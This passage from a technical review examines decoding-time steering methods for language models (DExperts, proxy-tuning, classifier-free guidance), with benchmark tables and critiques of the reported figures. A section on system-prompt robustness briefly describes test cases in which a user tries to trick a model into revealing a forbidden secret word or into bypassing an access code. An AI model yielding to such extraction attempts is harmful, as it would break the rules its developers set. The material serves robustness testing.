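| Method | Neutral prompts, steered positive | Negative prompts, steered positive | Neutral prompts, steered negative | Positive prompts, steered negative | Perplexity (positive / negative steering) |
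|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 99.1 | 29.3 |
| One sentiment model alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 24.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 / 65.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 8.7 | 39.6 | 58.4 / 84.1 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 34.1 | 93.8 | 46.0 / 44.2 |
| DExperts, large pair | 94.5 | 36.4 | 3.8 | 36.0 | 45.8 / 45.9 |

On neutral prompts, the large pair gave almost complete control. On adversarial prompts, whose sentiment opposes the target, it made 36% of continuations positive after negative prompts and 64% negative after positive prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse. The positive sentiment model alone did better on negative prompts, at 43.8%, but its perplexity was 64 because it tended to write about films whatever the subject. Steering away from one sentiment without an expert barely worked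 on adversarial prompts, since moving away from negative text can lead to neutral or unrelated text as easily as to positive text.

The automatic scores may overstate how well DExperts works, because the classifier and the steering models were trained on the same collection of film reviews. Wording typical of a favourable review could therefore raise the score of text that readers would not find especially positive. The human ratings are better evidence. On negative prompts, raters found DExperts more positive, more fluent and more relevant than all five alternatives, including unsteered GPT-2. On positive prompts, they judged its text more negative in 62% to 78% of comparisons with each alternative except GeDi. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and relevant.

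### How far the 2021 sweeps went

Liu and colleagues varied the steering strength, α, from −3.4 to 3.4 for sentiment and from 1.0 to 2.2 for toxicity, using 1,000 prompts for each. In both cases, the target attribute and perplexity increased smoothly as steering grew stronger. They argued that users could therefore choose a strength to suit the task, such as mild friendliness for a chatbot or heavy enthusiasm for an advertisement. They chose ±3.2 for sentiment because the curve was levelling off there, with smaller gains in sentiment for further losses in fluency.

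Part of that levelling off comes from the measure. At 94.5% positive, the percentage can rise by at most 5.5 points, so it would flatten even if the steering were still changing the text as fast as before. The adversarial prompts left far more room to rise, but the sweep used only neutral prompts.

The text did not collapse in either sweep. Perplexity at the chosen sentiment strengths was about 46, well above the unsteered 29 but below GeDi's. The continuations were also at most 20 tokens long, which left little room for a model to repeat itself or drift off topic. Restricting the choice of tokens to the base model's nucleus also excluded unlikely ones, such as "Oscar-winning" in the earlier film example. The smooth curves are good evidence about short passages at moderate strength, but they do not show at what strength the text breaks down.

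Some of the paper's examples suggest that meaning suffers before grammar does. At α = −3.2, the prompt about trust in automation produced a claim that automation will fail because its logic is "incoherent and artificial", which is grammatical but arguably too hostile to be useful. Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting sentences, replacing GPT-2 as the base model with BART, which reproduces its input. At α = −4.0, a sentence about cats playing with yarn was changed so that they played "with rotten cereal". At α = 2.0, a complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which mentions neither the food nor the staff. The researchers described the rewriting trial as preliminary and said it needed more work.

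### Two later tests of detoxification

In May 2026, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the detoxification experiment with GPT-2 Small as the base model and the expert and anti-expert released by the DExperts team. They began at the original setting, α = 2.0, but the text was repetitive, so they lowered α to 1.5 and added a *repetition penalty*, which reduces the scores of tokens already in the text. The original setting may have been too high because GPT-2 Small is weaker than GPT-2 Large, the original base model, or because the formula in their paper omits the restriction to the base model's nucleus. A value of α that works for one set of models may be too high for another.

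On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of continuations with a toxicity score below 0.5 rose from 95.8% to 100%. Surana and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt, which is an easier standard than the original one of taking the worst of 25. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that express prejudice against 13 minority groups without slurs or swearing, 98.5% of the steered continuations scored below 0.5. The failures included stereotypes presented as facts and compliments that implied an insult. Surana and colleagues argue that the anti-expert was trained on openly abusive comments, which contained too little of this kind of prejudice for DExperts to steer away from it.

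The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it. It didn't include a run of unsteered GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so we don't know whether steering removed most of the implicit toxicity or hardly any. Perplexity wasn't reported either, so we also don't know how much steering at 1.5 hurt fluency.

They measured about 0.2 seconds per continuation without steering, 2.0 with steering, and 3.2 with steering on ToxiGen, and took the last figure as a sign that adversarial prompts need more computation. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens on ToxiGen instead of 20, which by itself would raise the time from 2.0 seconds to about 3.0. The three models do the same work at each step whether or not the prompt is hostile. The tenfold slowdown from steering also looks too large to be a property of the method, since generation in the original experiments slowed by a factor of about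 3.5 with three models of equal size.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports a less favourable result for DExperts, which it compares with its own method. On 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three GPT-2 Large continuations per prompt, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation only from 0.639 to 0.562, while GeDi reduced it to 0.250.

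Perplexity barely moved either, from 4.13 to 4.18, so the steering seems to have changed little of the text. The likely reason is the temperature, which Saglam and Kalogerias set to 0.1 instead of the original 1. Dividing the base model's logits by 0.1 makes the gaps between them ten times as wide. If this happens before the method adds the contrast, an α of 2.0 has only the influence that 0.2 would have had. The nucleus would also shrink, often to a single token, and steering could not then change which token is chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for the failure of another method they tested, but not for DExperts. Their result is therefore weak evidence against DExperts, but it shows that α means little unless we also know the temperature and the order of the operations.

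DExperts can reuse one pair of fine-tuned models on any base model with the same vocabulary. In the GPT-3 test, the same pair of GPT-2 models that steered GPT-2 also steered GPT-3. This suggests that *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a different detoxification method, overstates a practical problem when it objects that DExperts needs a toxic model trained for each model that it steers.

### Proxy-tuning: a small pair steers a much larger model

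The expert and anti-expert can also be far smaller than the base model. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces *proxy-tuning*, which uses such a pair. The expert is a small fine-tuned model, and the anti-expert is the same model before fine-tuning. The difference between their logits represents what the fine-tuning taught, and adding it to a larger model's logits imitates fine-tuning the larger model. The standard strength is α = 1.

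The main experiment used Llama 2, a family of models from Meta that comes in untuned and chat versions. The chat version with 7 billion parameters (7B) was the expert, the untuned 7B model was the anti-expert, and the untuned 13B and 70B models were the base models. The table shows the results for the 70B base model.

| Test | 7B chat model alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat model |
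|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed, on average, 91% of the gap between the untuned model and its chat version at 13B, and 88% at 70B. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model, which anyone who uses proxy-tuning already has, closes about 87% of the gap at 13B and about 76% at 70B on its own. Steering the larger model therefore adds about 4 percentage points at 13B and 12 at 70B, chiefly from arithmetic and multiple choice. In arithmetic, where a large model's abilities should matter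 most, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap at 70B.

When the skill came from specialised training, proxy-tuning a larger model sometimes worked less well than using the small expert alone. With a 7B model tuned for Python code as the expert, proxy-tuning raised a 13B model's score on one programming benchmark from 33.7% to 65.7% of problems solved, but the expert alone solved 68.9%. Proxy-tuning beat the small expert in only one of four such comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialised.

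Proxy-tuning worked better when the researchers fine-tuned the small model on a single task. With an expert trained on arithmetic problems, the 70B model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the expert alone and 67.9% for a 70B model trained on the same task. More than 99.7% of the steered answers also used the training data's unusual format, which puts four hash marks before the final number and which the untuned model would rarely produce. A large contrast can make a very unlikely token the most likely one, which is a hazard in free text but is needed for this task.

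As α increased from 0.2 to 2.0 on the misleading questions, the share of true answers rose throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4 and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to refusals, which become more likely as the base model is steered more strongly towards a chat model. A perplexity score would probably not detect this side effect, because refusals are fluent.

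The steering changed the most likely token at only 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test, and mostly near the start of an answer. Steering only the first few tokens and then switching the small models off had limited success, because the untuned base model tended to go back to endless repetition without the steering to prevent it.

Like DExperts, proxy-tuning can work with a private model, but the evidence is narrow. Liu and colleagues tried to update OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on recent news. The interface returned only five token probabilities and allowed only one steered token per answer, so they used multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, which is close to a best case because the expert had trained on articles retrieved for those questions. Running the three models in turn took about 2.4 times as long as running a tuned 13B model and 1.5 times as long as a tuned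 70B one. The relative slowdown shrinks as the base model grows, because the small pair accounts for less of the total time.

### Longer answers and other vocabularies

Researchers still use proxy-tuning as a baseline, as in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025), and as a starting point for new methods. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for the models to share a vocabulary by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. With this method, a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters steered Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the steered Llama consistently outperformed both the unsteered Llama and the small expert.

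The most informative later test of steering strength involves long reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that usually gives short solutions. Their expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, checking its work and backtracking, and their anti-expert was the same model before that training. Answers could run to 8,192 tokens, about 400 times the limit in the DExperts experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

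| α | AIME 2025 | AMC 23 | Average length on AMC 23 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 835 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Performance did not trade off smoothly with steering strength, as it had in 2021. Half strength was worse than no steering on both sets, full strength was the best setting, and one and a half times full strength lost much or all of the gain. Someone who raised α from zero and stopped at the first sign of harm would never have reached full strength. Half strength may have made the model start longer solutions without making it good at finishing them, since its answers were nearly three times as long as the unsteered ones but less often correct. The test covers only three non-zero strengths and two small sets of problems, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. On AMC 23, however, the scores at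 0.5 and 1.5 were both more than 20 points below the score at full strength, which is hard to attribute to chance.

In a later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the gains at α = 1 extended beyond mathematics, with an average relative improvement of 21.5% across six benchmarks, including science questions and programming. They also used the same small pair to steer Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models by matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. Direct training was still much better where it was possible. Proxy-tuning closed only 30% of the gap between the 32B model and a version of it trained on 800,000 examples of long reasoning.

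Even at the best strength, steering from the first token tended to make the text repetitive. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept α at zero for the first 100 tokens. Without this delay, accuracy on AMC 23 fell from 62.2% to 50.9%, below the unsteered model's accuracy, and the average answer grew from 4,343 to 6,442 tokens.

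## Steering with and without the prompt: classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance produces a contrast by running the model that is already writing with and without the user's prompt, whereas DExperts and proxy-tuning need two extra models. The attribute it controls is therefore how closely the text follows the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues illustrate this with the opening "Today in France". At a guidance scale (γ) of 0, the text is about chickens laying eggs. At intermediate scales, citizens celebrate Christmas or Thanksgiving, and at 1.5 they celebrate Bastille Day.

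### From an image classifier to Bayes' rule

Guidance began with diffusion models for images. An early version, *classifier guidance*, uses a separate classifier to judge whether the developing image matches a label, such as "dog", and pushes the image towards a better match. If x is the image and c is the label or caption, the method aims for

P_γ(x|c) ∝ P(x) · P(c|x)^γ

At γ = 0 the classifier has no influence, and at γ = 1 it has the weight given by Bayes' rule, which results in ordinary generation from the caption. Raising γ above 1 gives the classifier more weight than this, and the images then score better on a standard measure of quality but vary less.

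The classifier is the weak part. It can often recognise a dog from a few features and ignore the rest of the picture, as *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out. A model that generates pictures from captions can't do this, because it has to assign a high probability to the whole image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore replaced the classifier with the generator's own predictions. By Bayes' rule,

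P(c|x) = P(x|c) · P(c) / P(x)

The caption is fixed, so P(c) is the same for every image and drops out of the proportionality. Substituting what remains into the formula for classifier guidance gives

P(x) · [P(x|c) / P(x)]^γ = P(x|c)^γ / P(x)^(γ−1)

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the guidance formula given earlier. The ratio in square brackets takes the place of the classifier. It is large when an image is much more likely with the caption than without it, as we would expect if the image fits the caption.

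The method still needs predictions without a caption, which an image model trained only with captions hasn't learned to make. Ho and Salimans trained a single network to make predictions with and without a label, using an empty label for the unconditional ones. Park and colleagues note that developers have since applied the formula to image and music generators that work token by token.

### Dropping the prompt from a text model

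In a language model, x is the next token and c is the prompt. No special training is necessary because language models learn from passages of limited length, many of which start partway through a document, so they already learn to predict text without its preceding context. For the second pass, the software leaves out the prompt and supplies only what the model has written so far. Before the model has written anything, it still needs some input, so Sanchez and colleagues kept the last token of the prompt in their benchmark tests.

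This convenience depends on the type of model. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a text generator that predicts continuous vectors before converting them to tokens, and it had to be trained with a separate mode in which it could not see the preceding text. Guidance scales from 1.5 to 3.0 worked best, and higher values made the text more coherent but less diverse. The paper's most striking comparison is between incoherent words at a scale of 0 and sensible continuations at 2, but this is weak evidence for the benefit of steering because ordinary generation corresponds to a scale of 1.

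Sanchez and colleagues prompted a model with "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and, at each step, ranked the vocabulary by how much the contrast favoured each token. After "Notre Dame" the top token was "Cathedral", and after a full stop it was often "Dragon" or "dragons". Unrelated places and dates, such as "Queensland" and "1913", ranked near the bottom. But after "flew" the top five tokens included the fragments "ukong" and "skelet" as well as the sensible "swoop". With very strong guidance, the model would eventually generate rare tokens like these.

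### Negative prompts

The second pass can use a negative prompt instead of no prompt. People who generate images often use negative prompts such as "bad quality, deformed", an example from *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026).

In chatbots, a negative prompt can single out one instruction in the *system prompt*, the instructions that developers usually place before the conversation. Sanchez and colleagues edited a default system prompt that asked the model to "write an appropriate response" so that it asked for a sad response instead. They used the edited version as the prompt and the default as the negative prompt. Both contain the same user question and nearly the same instructions, so most of their effects cancel, and the remaining difference is mainly about sadness.

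Others had tried similar subtractions on narrower problems. Sanchez and colleagues mention *PREADD* and *context-aware decoding*. PREADD puts a toxic or biased passage before the prompt and steers away from the result. Context-aware decoding leaves the source document out of the second pass so that a summary will stick more closely to the document.

### Question answering at a guidance scale of 1.5

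In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on 15 models from three families: GPT-2, Pythia (a set of open research models) and Meta's first LLaMA models. They used nine standard tests, most of which require the model only to answer in a word or two or choose between given options. LAMBADA, for example, asks for the last word of a passage. The table compares ordinary prompting with γ = 1.5 for the smallest and largest LLaMA models, and the last column shows how many models improved across all three families.

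| Test | LLaMA-7B, γ = 1 | LLaMA-7B, γ = 1.5 | LLaMA-65B, γ = 1 | LLaMA-65B, γ = 1.5 | Improved, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 15 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuation) | 73.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 15 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3 | 75.4 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 15 |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 52.5 | 58.9 | 79.7 | 84.2 | 15 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.4 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 14 |
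| ARC, challenge (harder school science) | 41.5 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 11 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 10 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56.0 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 6 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 0 |

The improvement on LAMBADA is large and appears in every model. It also fits the mechanism. The missing word usually depends on something earlier in the passage, and a model without the passage can predict only generally common words, so subtracting its predictions removes much of those words' advantage. Li and colleagues used the same idea against "I don't know", and it may also help in multiple choice, where an option can score higher because its wording is common.

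Sanchez and colleagues emphasised that LLaMA-7B with guidance beat PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that scored 77.9%. This is less remarkable than it sounds, since LLaMA-65B scored 79.1% without guidance. LLaMA-7B's gains on SciQ are also somewhat suspect. Its unguided score was 66.3%, below the 72.1% of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, so there may be a problem with the baseline.

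They named the harder ARC questions and Winogrande as exceptions and said they didn't know why. The full results contain others. BoolQ scores fell for all four LLaMA models, although they rose for nearly all the other models. TriviaQA scores fell for all seven models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, while those of the eight smaller models improved or stayed the same. This suggests that guidance may not help larger models recall facts. The losses were only a few points, but applying γ = 1.5 to every task would make some answers worse.

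### Two passes for every token

Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation, so a user could instead run a model twice as large. Sanchez and colleagues compared these options and found no significant difference on five of the nine tests. Guidance did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and the larger model did better on TriviaQA and Winogrande. They concluded that a guided model can generally perform as well as one twice its size.

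This seems generous. With so few models, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, and the comparison used the best guidance scale for each model, which someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance. The result is more useful to people who can't get a larger model or fit one in memory.

Memory depends on the length of the text, because a model caches intermediate results for each token and guidance needs two caches. Let M be the memory for the smaller model's parameters, C its cache per token and C′ the cache per token of a model twice the size. For a text of S tokens, the guided model needs M + 2CS and the larger one needs 2M + C′S. These are equal when

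S = M / (2C − C′)

With invented but plausible figures of 14 gigabytes for M, 0.5 megabytes for C and 0.8 megabytes for C′, the guided model uses less memory up to 70,000 tokens. A server handling many conversations at once would reach that total much sooner than one serving a single user.

### Programs and arithmetic at higher scales

The question-answering comparison covers only two guidance scales. For code, Sanchez and colleagues tested six on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems in which the model's program must pass a series of tests. They sampled many programs per problem and reported the percentage of problems solved within 1, 10 and 100 tries. The table shows most of the results for CodeGen-350M, a small model trained on Python, at three sampling temperatures.

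| γ | Temp. 0.2, 1 try | Temp. 0.2, 10 tries | Temp. 0.2, 100 tries | Temp. 0.6, 1 try | Temp. 0.6, 100 tries | Temp. 0.8, 1 try | Temp. 0.8, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 7.2 | 29.4 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 20.1 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 7.8 | 22.5 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 24.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 26.1 |
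| 1.75 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 23.7 | 7.7 | 24.2 |
| 2.0 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 21.3 |

At the lowest temperature, the one-try score rises from 11.0% to 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and then falls to 8.6% at γ = 2.0. The gain is tiny (one problem is worth 0.6 percentage points) and is gone by γ = 1.5. For this model at this temperature, the figures don't support Sanchez and colleagues' description of performance as increasing up to γ = 1.5.

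The score for 100 tries falls immediately, from 22.0% to 20.1% at γ = 1.1 and eventually to 17.6%. Many hard problems have a small chance of success without guidance and none with it. A weak model sometimes solves such a problem by trying something unusual, and guidance makes unusual attempts rarer. The loss is larger at a temperature of 0.8, but at 0.6 there is none until γ = 2.0.

The paper also gives results for the 2-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, but the two sets of figures are identical in every entry, at all three temperatures. Both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference version contain the duplicate figures. At least one set must be a copying error, and it's impossible to tell which, so neither is usable as evidence about larger models.

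Two smaller experiments show that guidance can improve the form of a program. GPT-J, a general language model, wrote in the intended programming language 73% of the time without guidance and 86% of the time at γ = 1.25. When CodeGen-350M completed a function that draws a red square, its programs at γ = 2.0 were more often free of syntax errors and more often returned the right type of data. But better form does not guarantee a correct program. On HumanEval, CodeGen-350M solved fewer problems at γ = 2.0 than without guidance at two of the three temperatures.

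Arithmetic gave a clearer example. Sanchez and colleagues asked two larger models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, to reason step by step through GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A long chain of reasoning sometimes ends without an answer in the required format. Mild guidance made this less common and raised accuracy. Past γ = 1.5, the answers were still in the right format, but the reasoning got worse and accuracy dropped, so a developer who checked only the format would miss the problem. Guidance had the same effects on AQuA, a second set of problems.

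### Fewer options, in a different order

The loss of unusual attempts suggests that guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Sanchez and colleagues checked this by measuring *entropy*, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain:

H = −Σᵢ P(i) · log P(i)

Guidance lowered the average entropy of predictions by Falcon-7B, an open model, from 5.4 to 4.7 across 32,902 prompts. If the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, this is like going from about 220 equally likely options to about 110. The nucleus also shrank.

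Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy, with much less computation. But unlike guidance, it can't change which token is most likely or how the others rank. In an invented example, a story about a dragon in Paris has reached "It landed on the", and only three words can come next. The last two columns both have an entropy of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary prompting.

| Next token | Without prompt | With prompt | Guidance, γ = 1.5 | Temperature 0.6 |
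|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| cathedral | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| sea | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The lower temperature favours "city" because it was already the more likely word. Guidance favours "cathedral" because the prompt made it four times as likely and made "city" slightly less likely. Sanchez and colleagues found this kind of reordering among the top tokens in real predictions. The two controls still overlap, since both remove unlikely options. That may be why guidance did less harm to CodeGen's one-try scores at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.2, where there was little randomness left to remove.

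Guidance also differs from *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Falcon's instruction-tuned version had a similar entropy to the guided model, but their most likely tokens were mostly different. The guided model's difficulty in predicting each text correlated more strongly with the original model's (0.94) than with the tuned model's (0.70). Sanchez and colleagues took this as a sign that guidance and instruction tuning might complement each other.

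### Instructions and relevance in a blind study

Sanchez and colleagues used the strongest guidance in their paper on chatbots. They combined 25 edited system prompts, such as a request for a sad response, with 46 user questions. For each of 1,740 combinations, GPT4All-J, an open chatbot, wrote one answer without guidance and one with a guidance scale chosen at random from 1 to 6. The default system prompt served as the negative prompt. Volunteers compared the two answers without knowing which was guided, and chose which better followed the system prompt and which better addressed the user's question.

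Instruction-following peaked at γ = 3, where the volunteers preferred the guided answer 75% of the time. They preferred it 52% of the time for relevance to the question, so guidance at that scale did not seem to reduce relevance. From γ = 4 relevance declined, according to the preprint. A caption in the 2024 version says that it "stays constant", though the text there claims undamaged relevance only for γ = 3. The 611 votes were spread over six scales, so each scale had only about 100, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 75% preference is well outside that margin, but a moderate decline in relevance would be hard to establish or rule out.

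In one sample answer at γ = 5, guidance made the model follow the system prompt more closely but made its answer somewhat less accurate. The system prompt asked for enthusiasm, and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm used people's Facebook data for political campaigns. The unguided model gave a sober summary. The guided model began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and described the firm as "essentially hacking people's brains".

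Except with negative prompts, the best scales for text were mostly below 2, compared with 3 to 5 for images. Sanchez and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that the softmax links all the tokens, so changing the largest logit changes every probability. Another is that predictions with and without a prompt may differ more for text than for images. This would also explain why a scale of 3 worked for the chatbot. Its two system prompts differed by only a few words, so the contrast was probably small and needed a larger multiple to have the same effect.

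Sanchez and colleagues also compared guidance with FUDGE on GPT-2, using the prompt "That was a good movie!" to make text positive and "Don't be mean" to make it less toxic. They scored the results with a separate classifier. Guidance raised the likelihood of the desired label by 0.312 for sentiment and 0.523 for toxicity, compared with 0.065 and 0.045 for FUDGE. FUDGE was also about 100 times slower. The comparison covers only one small model and one prompt per attribute, and they acknowledge that a classifier may be better when a good prompt is hard to find.

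### Do the gains hold in newer models?

Models in 2023 often followed instructions poorly. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, tested guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a more recent model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They wanted chatbots to obey the system prompt even when a user's message conflicts with it.

In one test, the system prompt describes a guessing game whose answer is "submarine" and forbids the model to reveal it. The user claims that an earlier message already contains the answer and that printing it again is therefore fine. The second pass uses either the user's message with no system prompt or, in this group of tests only, the system prompt without its list of rules. Mu and colleagues also blocked any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, to keep guidance from selecting implausible words.

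They tried scales from 1.0 to 2.0 on five groups of tests, first with Meta's model and then with a version they had trained further to obey system prompts, partly on pairs of good and bad responses. The table gives the percentage of tests passed at three of the scales. System-Rules has two figures in each cell, one for each kind of negative prompt.

| Test | Llama 3.1, γ = 1 | Llama 3.1, γ = 1.5 | Llama 3.1, γ = 2 | Further trained, γ = 1 | Further trained, γ = 1.5 | Further trained, γ = 2 |
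|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten conflicts and requests | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Distraction by unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| System-Rules (games and security rules) | 62.3 / 62.3 | 61.8 / 63.5 | 60.7 / 63.3 | 85.3 / 85.3 | 84.7 / 85.9 | 84.4 / 86.1 |
| TensorTrust (attempts to steal or bypass a code) | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
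| System-IFEval (exact formatting requests) | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |

For Meta's model, the gains held on some tests. It became much better at following exact requests and at ignoring distractions, which were worked examples of translation or role-play placed in the conversation to lead it off task. Both gains clearly exceed the statistical uncertainty. The gains on handwritten prompts and TensorTrust are small enough to be partly chance, and the System-Rules score hardly changed. Mu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all the benchmarks, but elsewhere in the paper they make an exception for System-Rules, which matches the results more closely.

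The model with further training gained little or nothing from guidance. Even without guidance, it beat Meta's model at every guidance scale on all five groups of tests. Guidance seems to have helped less because the training had already corrected much of the same weakness. This result goes against the earlier hope that guidance and training would complement each other, but it comes from one model and one training recipe.

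Mu and colleagues found it surprising that guidance works, because models usually perform best under the conditions they were trained for, and nobody trains a language model to have its predictions adjusted in this way. They suggest that guidance amplifies mechanisms the model already has for following the system prompt. The distraction results fit this explanation, because comparing the model's own predictions was enough to improve its behaviour, so those predictions evidently already reflected what the system prompt required.

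Performance did not break down sharply by γ = 2, and most scores were flat from about 1.5 onwards. Blocking implausible tokens may have helped, though Mu and colleagues found that the benefit was modest. More importantly, the tests check whether a response obeys its instructions, not whether it is well written or factually correct, so we can't tell from them whether newer models would avoid the losses on TriviaQA and BoolQ or the decline in arithmetic above γ = 1.5.

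Popular open-source software has included guidance for language models since the work of Sanchez and colleagues. But guidance "is not widely adopted" for running large language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, which applies the contrast during training instead. A likely reason is that guidance doubles the computation for every answer, while further training is done only once. The training also worked better than guidance at getting models to obey system prompts.

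## Steering chat models by contrasting two prompts

Developers train chat models to be helpful and articulate, and this training can override a system prompt that asks for something else. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old child but still answers, when a user asks for the melting point of iron, that it is 1,538 degrees Celsius. They propose a control called *system prompt strength*, which sets how closely the model follows the prompt.

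At each step, the model processes the conversation twice, once with the wanted system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The method then adds a multiple of the difference:

z_wanted + α(z_wanted − z_default)

This is classifier-free guidance with the default prompt as the negative prompt, so α = 1 corresponds to a guidance scale of 2.

Dong and colleagues tested strengths of 0, 1 and 2 on five open-weight chat models: Qwen 2.5 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They always chose the top-scoring token. Their formula does not limit which tokens steering can promote.

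### Following exact instructions

IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write at least 300 words". Dong and colleagues moved these instructions into the system prompt and left the rest of the request in the user's message. The table gives the percentage of instructions each model followed under the strict version of the check.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
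|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

Every model did best at α = 1, and all except Llama did worse at α = 2 than without steering. The average gain at α = 1 is 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives it as 5.2. Llama accounts for more than half of the total gain. The text also claims that models with lower starting scores benefit most, but the three Qwen models started lowest and gained only one or two points each.

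Mu and colleagues found a gain of about 9 points for the same Llama model on a similar test, so Llama's improvement is probably real. The results for the other four models give little reason to expect as large a gain elsewhere.

Steering may help more when the prompt is badly worded. Dong and colleagues tested five wordings of the instructions on the smallest Qwen model. Without steering, its scores ranged from about 57% to 64%. At α = 1 they ranged from 65% to 69%, and the wording that had done worst now did best. The table above uses the wording that gained least, so it may understate the benefit for this model.

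### Playing a weak student

The more unusual tests asked models to act against their training. In one, the system prompt told the model to answer school math problems as either a weak or a strong student. A tutoring company might want a model that can convincingly play a weak student to train teachers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which should be low for the weak student and high for the strong one.

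| Model | Weak, α = 0 | Weak, α = 1 | Weak, α = 2 | Strong, α = 0 | Strong, α = 1 | Strong, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

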